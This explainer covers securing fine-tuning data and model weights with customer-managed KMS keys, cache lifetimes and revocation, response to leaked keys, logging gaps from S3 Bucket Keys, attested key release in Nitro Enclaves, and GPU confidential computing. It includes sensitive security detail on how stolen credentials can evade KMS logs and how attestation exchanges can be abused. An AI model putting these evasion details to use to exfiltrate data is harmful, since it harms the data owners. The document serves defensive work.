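Fireworks AI runs and fine-tunes models for other companies. Its *Customer-Managed Encryption Keys (CMEK)* describes how customers can keep the root key for their fine-tuning data in their own KMS at AWS, Google Cloud or Azure. The customer allows Fireworks only to call Encrypt and Decrypt on that key. Fireworks uses ordinary envelope encryption, with a separate data key for each dataset or checkpoint. It caches each unwrapped key for about five minutes and then discards it, so later reads need a new KMS call.

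Suppose a job fetches a checkpoint's key at 10:00 and the customer disables the root key at 10:02. A job that starts at 10:03 fails immediately. The running job can use its cached key until about 10:05, then fails because the KMS won't unwrap the key again. If the customer enables the root key at 10:20, new jobs work straight away. Only destroying the root key can make the data permanently unrecoverable, although Fireworks warns that disabling it has the same effect. AWS describes disabling as temporary and easily undone, and recommends it as the safe alternative to deletion.

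The scheme covers only LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original model unchanged, so the checkpoints are far smaller than 1 TB. It protects intermediate checkpoints but not yet the final weights. A job that read a dataset at 10:00 still has the decrypted data after the key expires.

The five-minute limit works only if the software holding the key enforces it, because a KMS cannot delete a key from another machine's memory. The customer's log records every call, including those that fail after revocation, so the customer can check that a busy job renews its key about every five minutes. The log cannot show whether an intruder copied the key between calls.

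Some systems keep keys for much longer. AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys* gives the example of an encrypted volume on EBS, Amazon's network disk service. When a host attaches the volume, the server's encryption hardware receives the data key and keeps it until the host detaches the volume, even if an administrator disables the root key in the meantime. A training node that keeps a checkpoint volume attached for a 90-day run can therefore read it for all 90 days, even if the root key is disabled in the first week. To end the node's access sooner, the administrator also has to detach the volume.

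### Choosing a cache lifetime

A short cache lifetime makes revocation take effect sooner but leaves jobs more vulnerable to KMS outages. Fireworks says running jobs fail if an outage outlasts the cache window. A job may fail before the outage has lasted that long, because a key it fetched four minutes before the outage has only about a minute left.

A cache can avoid this by renewing keys early. If it renews every key after r minutes and the lifetime is T, each key has at least T − r minutes left when an outage begins. The operator can then choose T as follows:

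1. Measure the loading time L. T should be at least L, so that a host which receives its key at the start of a cold restart can finish loading even if the KMS then goes down.
2. Decide how long an outage, O, the running hosts should survive. T should be at least r + O.
3. Decide how long after revocation, R, a well-behaved host may go on using the key. T should be at most R − d. The allowance d covers the time the change takes to spread through the KMS and the time a host needs to finish a file it has already opened.
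4. Choose the shortest lifetime that meets these conditions:

$$\max(L,\ r + O) \le T \le R - d$$

Suppose the example cluster loads in 12 minutes, with 50 files per process. A small service on each host caches the key, so that a crashed job can reload on the same machines, and renews it every five minutes. The laboratory wants reloads to work through a ten-minute outage, and wants all hosts to stop using a revoked key within 30 minutes. It allows one minute for the change to spread and 15 seconds to finish an open file, so d is 1.25 minutes:

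$$\max(12,\ 5 + 10) = 15 \le T \le 28.75$$

The laboratory should choose 15 minutes. The renewals add 500 calls every five minutes, which would take five seconds even at Google's limit of 100 calls a second for external keys. If each process read a single 31 GB file instead, finishing an open file could take the whole 12 minutes. That would lower the upper limit to 17 minutes, so 15 would still work.

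With a ten-minute limit on revocation, no lifetime would meet all the conditions. The laboratory would have to load faster, renew more often or tolerate only shorter outages. If leader nodes cut loading time to two minutes, the cache renewed keys every minute and the laboratory tolerated outages of only up to five minutes, any lifetime between 6 and 8.75 minutes would work.

The conflict is milder if the cache drops a key as soon as the KMS refuses to renew it, and keeps the key for its full lifetime only when the KMS doesn't respond. In the example, hosts would then normally stop within about five minutes of the change taking effect, except for files already open. The operator still has to plan for 15 minutes, because an intruder who controls the network can block the renewals.

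A cache that keeps renewing a key holds it indefinitely, and T then limits only how long the host can go without a response from the KMS. The service therefore needs a separate rule for when to stop renewing, such as when the scheduler ends the job. A host that loads only once should erase the key as soon as loading finishes and rely on expiry only if that erasure fails.

### After a key leaks

Disabling the root key does not affect a copied data key, so the laboratory has to re-encrypt the checkpoint under a new data key and delete every copy of the old ciphertext. How much this helps depends on what the attacker already has.

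| The attacker has | Disabling the root key | Re-encrypting and deleting old copies |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials that permit Decrypt | Stops further unwrapping | Needed only for data keys the attacker has already unwrapped |
| The encrypted checkpoint | Stops the KMS from unwrapping its key later | Cannot reach the stolen copy |
| The data key | No effect | Works if it finishes before the attacker obtains a copy |
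| Both the data key and the encrypted checkpoint | No effect | No effect |

In the last case, the laboratory can only treat the model as stolen.

If the thief has only the ciphertext, the laboratory can protect everything it still needs with another root key and then delete the old one. The KMS can then no longer unwrap the stolen checkpoint's data key, although any host that still has that data key in memory remains a risk.

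A host needs the old data key to read the old ciphertext, so an administrator who disabled the root key in the first minutes has to enable it again. Before re-enabling it, the administrator should narrow the key policy so that only one clean machine can call Decrypt.

The operator can find files that use the leaked data key by searching headers or metadata for the same wrapped key. This search misses some files if someone has rewrapped the data key under another root key, because the wrapped copies then differ.

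Deleting all the old copies is difficult. In an S3 bucket with versioning, an ordinary delete hides the file but keeps the old version. Replicas and backups have their own copies, and a retention lock, which organisations use against ransomware, can prevent deletion until a set date. A laboratory that follows the official advice to archive every release also has to delete those archives.

A leaked branch key creates much more work. In the earlier example, one version of a branch key covered 2,160 hourly checkpoints, or about 2.2 PB. Re-encrypting them all at 10 GB a second would take two and a half days. The laboratory should probably delete the older checkpoints, which it is unlikely to need, and re-encrypt the rest starting with the most recent.

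### What Bucket Keys remove from checks and logs

According to AWS, when S3 serves a request with a bucket-level key it already has, it does not call KMS, so the request is not checked against the root key's policy.

Caching the bucket-level key in S3 weakens revocation. If an administrator removes a role's Decrypt permission from the key policy at 09:05, S3 may keep decrypting checkpoints for that role until its copy of the key expires. AWS says only that this period is limited. To stop the reads sooner, the administrator should also remove the role's permission to read the bucket, which S3 checks separately.

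Bucket Keys also remove evidence of individual reads from the KMS log. Suppose an evaluation job reads a checkpoint at 02:00. At 02:10, an intruder with stolen credentials for the same role downloads its 200 GB of weights in 16 MB ranges, which takes 12,500 requests. Without Bucket Keys, the KMS log should contain 12,500 Decrypt entries for the intruder's download, each naming the object. With Bucket Keys, S3 may still have the key it fetched for the evaluation job, so the log may contain no entries for the intruder's download, only the 02:00 call, which names the bucket.

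| What the investigator wants to know | KMS log without Bucket Keys | KMS log with Bucket Keys | Storage access log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which checkpoint someone read | Yes | No, only the bucket | Yes |
| When each read happened | Yes | Only when S3 called the KMS | Yes |
| How much data left the bucket | Roughly, from the number of calls | No | Yes |
| Which role read it | Yes | Only for reads that caused a call | Yes |

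AWS offers two storage logs that fill the gap. CloudTrail data events record individual S3 requests, including the caller's identity and the object's name. S3 server access logs record similar details, but AWS delivers them on a best-effort basis, so some entries may arrive late or not at all. CloudTrail data events are therefore better evidence, although they cost more. Both logs are off by default, and neither covers reads made before the operator turned it on.

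Client-side encryption leaves a similar gap. The KMS log records who unwrapped a data key but not who downloaded the ciphertext. An investigator who suspects that someone copied a key from memory needs the storage log to find out whether the attacker also downloaded the ciphertext from the bucket.

### Permissions that end with the job

A simple release rule lets a job use a key only while the job is running. AWS's *Encryption at rest for multi-turn reinforcement learning* describes such a rule for SageMaker jobs. The rule uses grants, which are KMS permissions that name a recipient and a set of operations without changing the key's policy.

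When a customer starts a job with their own root key, SageMaker creates a write grant that lets it encrypt and decrypt the checkpoints and temporary data it stores for the job. If the job continues from an earlier job's checkpoint, SageMaker may also create a read grant, which allows only decryption of the earlier data. Both grants end automatically when the job completes.

Each grant also requires an encryption context containing the job's identifier. A service acting for one job therefore cannot use that job's grant to unwrap another job's checkpoint key. The KMS log records the identifier, so an investigator can match each Decrypt call to a job.

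This service does not cache data keys. Every S3 read or write calls the KMS, so when a grant ends, access should stop at the next read. This presumably holds only if S3 Bucket Keys are off.

The grants have two limits. First, they cover only the service's access to data on its own platform. The job saves results to the customer's bucket through an ordinary role, which keeps its Decrypt permission after the job ends unless the customer removes it. Second, a grant that lasts as long as the job gives little protection when the job is a 90-day training run. A laboratory that builds its own system could instead issue a grant for each load and retire it when loading finishes. In the example cluster, the hosts would then have no Decrypt permission for the roughly 47 hours between restarts, so an intruder on a host could not unwrap a key unnoticed during that time.

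### Releasing a key only to attested software

The permissions above depend on credentials, which an intruder can steal. Attestation, signed evidence from hardware about which software a machine is running, adds a condition that stolen credentials alone do not meet. On AWS, this is usually done in a Nitro Enclave, an isolated virtual machine whose memory the host cannot read. The enclave has no disk or network connection, so the host passes the enclave's messages to the KMS.

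Trail of Bits describes the exchange, which works like this when an enclave needs a checkpoint's data key:

1. The enclave creates a public and private key pair. It requests an attestation document from the Nitro system, which signs the public key together with measurements (hashes) of the enclave's software.
2. The enclave sends the KMS a Decrypt request containing the wrapped data key and the document. It also needs ordinary AWS credentials.
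3. The KMS checks the signature, confirms that the document is at most five minutes old, and compares the measurements with those in the key policy.
4. The KMS unwraps the data key and encrypts it with the enclave's public key. The response field that normally holds the readable key stays empty, according to AWS.
5. The enclave decrypts the data key with its private key, which has never left the enclave.

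The host carries both messages but has access only to an encrypted data key. An enclave can use GenerateDataKey in the same way to save checkpoints. The direct Encrypt call does not support attestation.

Attestation can also help enforce key expiry. If the KMS releases the key only to approved software, and that software erases the key after loading the checkpoint, an operator no longer has to trust every host's administrator to delete it. The software still has to work correctly, since a measurement identifies the code but doesn't prove that it has no bugs.

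### Where the exchange can fail

The key policy is the most likely weak point. Trail of Bits gives an example policy with two statements. One lets an enclave role decrypt only if the enclave has the right measurement, and the other gives the account's "root" every KMS permission. The root statement lets any role in the account decrypt without attestation if the role's own permissions allow it, though an administrator might assume that it covers only the root user. AWS includes a statement of this kind in its default key policy, so if an operator only adds the enclave rule, such roles can still decrypt without attestation. Trail of Bits recommends naming a specific administrator instead of root and making sure that this administrator cannot call Decrypt.

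A second weakness is that the attestation document is not tied to the request that carries it. A malicious host can copy the document and reuse it for up to five minutes with a different wrapped key or a different operation. The host cannot read the responses, but it may be able to confuse the enclave by giving it the wrong response.

An attacker who can alter the traffic can also replace the KMS's response with a data key of their own choice, encrypted with the enclave's public key, which is not secret. An enclave that is saving a checkpoint might then encrypt the weights under a key the attacker knows. To prevent this, the enclave itself has to open the TLS connection to the KMS and accept only certificates issued by the certificate authority built into its image.

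A key policy that checks PCR0, a measurement that identifies the exact enclave image, must change with every software update. A policy that checks PCR8, which identifies whoever signed the image, can stay the same across updates, but anyone who steals the signing key can then get a malicious enclave approved.

Anyone who can edit the key policy can give themselves access to the key. A laboratory can forbid all policy changes, but if the policy names an exact image, even a loader updated only to fix a bug would be unable to decrypt old checkpoints. AWS support can also undo the ban by restoring a default policy.

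Trail of Bits also found vulnerabilities in AWS's C library for enclaves that could let a host attack the enclave. It advises developers to avoid the library.

### Confidential computing on accelerators

A Nitro Enclave cannot use a GPU, so it can decrypt a checkpoint but not train the model. It could still decrypt each process's shard and pass it to that process while keeping the data key inside the enclave. An intruder on the host would then get that shard but not the key to the rest of the checkpoint. The enclave would have to decrypt 250 GB per node in the example cluster, so an operator should measure its decryption speed first.

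AWS also supports attestation for whole virtual machines through NitroTPM, a security component that records which software the machine started with. The KMS returns the data key in the same encrypted form, but the protected area is the entire machine, which contains far more software than an enclave and gives an intruder more to attack.

Confidential computing can protect the weights as well as the key. The server's processor runs the job in a confidential virtual machine, and the GPU runs in a matching protected mode. Nvidia says its attestation service checks evidence from both before model decryption keys go to the virtual machine. This check typically happens once, at start-up. Expiry still matters because a later change to the release policy doesn't remove a key from a machine that already has one.

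NIST has published a draft on this kind of key release. Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll (2026), in *Hardware-Enabled Security*, describe a virtual machine that has to prove its state before it can decrypt a machine-learning model:

1. The virtual machine creates an RSA key pair and obtains signed evidence from Intel TDX, the processor feature that isolates it.
2. Intel's attestation service checks the evidence and returns a token that includes the public key.
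3. The virtual machine sends the token to a key broker, which compares it with a release policy.
4. If the values match, the broker requests the model's decryption key from a key management system, which applies a policy of its own.
5. The broker encrypts the key for the virtual machine, which decrypts first the key and then the model.

Having two separate policies is useful because a mistake in one does not necessarily release the key. But the broker handles the decryption key in plaintext, so it is also a key-holding host. On AWS, the KMS encrypts the data key directly for the enclave, without a broker.

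The draft describes a small demonstration that uses sample health data on a virtual machine without a GPU. Knoll works for Intel, and the example relies on Intel's products. For convenience, the demonstration turns off certificate checks between the virtual machine and the broker and keeps passwords in an unencrypted file, though the draft warns against storing secrets this way in production. The demonstration's workflow ends when the model is ready to use and has no step for discarding the key. The draft came out in May 2026, and the comment period closed on 13 July.

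The slowdown from confidential computing depends heavily on the workload. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, compared the same server, with eight B200 GPUs, with protection on and off. Running a well-configured model was about 1 to 3% slower. Training was usually 10 to 13% slower, but 24% slower for one model in an 8-bit number format. The slowdown came from encrypting traffic between the GPUs, and the calculations were almost unaffected. At 10 to 13%, a 90-day training run would take about 9 to 12 days longer.

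The authors work for Confidential.ai, and they did not test whether the protection withstands attack. Their results cover only one server. With confidential mode on, the network card can't access GPU memory directly, so traffic between servers has to pass through the host's memory over an encrypted link that carries about 10 GB a second per GPU. Loading a 31 GB shard over that link takes about three seconds. Training is a bigger concern, because all 125 copies of the model in the example cluster exchange corrections after every batch. With 16-bit corrections and a common exchange method, each GPU would send and receive roughly 12.5 GB. This would add at least 1.2 seconds per batch unless the software overlaps the transfer with other work, so the slowdown on 500 nodes could be well above 13%.

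Older hardware performs worse, even for running models. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) measured response times 21 to 30% longer on a single H100. Software may explain part of the difference, since Asad and Grunseid found penalties of 30 to 40% on the B200 with unsuitable settings.

Researchers have broken some of these protections. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) forged Intel attestation reports using a small device on the memory bus, and *SKYFALL* describes how privileged software can extract data from AMD's confidential virtual machines. The GPU side is also hard for outsiders to examine because Nvidia's system is proprietary and very complex, as *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* points out.

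Vendors are nevertheless extending these products to the largest models. Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) reports that on 21 October Nvidia launched Confidential Bare Metal, which lets developers of frontier models protect their weights on dedicated servers in other companies' data centers. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises performance comparable to that of unencrypted models, but a laboratory should test that claim on a multi-node training job.

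The Weight Custody Manifest, an open format from the company OPAQUE, attempts to standardise the release rules by putting the conditions for releasing a model's weights in a file that accompanies the model. Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* describes the aim as letting customers run a model on their own machines while only an approved application can use the weights. The format has not yet been publicly proven on real hardware. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, notes that the demonstration used synthetic attestation evidence.

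A laboratory can use attested key release before it is ready to train in confidential mode. The service that keeps branch keys and unwraps data keys needs no GPU, so the laboratory can run it in a few enclaves without slowing the training nodes. Training hosts would still receive individual data keys, but an intruder on a host could no longer copy a branch key that opens thousands of checkpoints.
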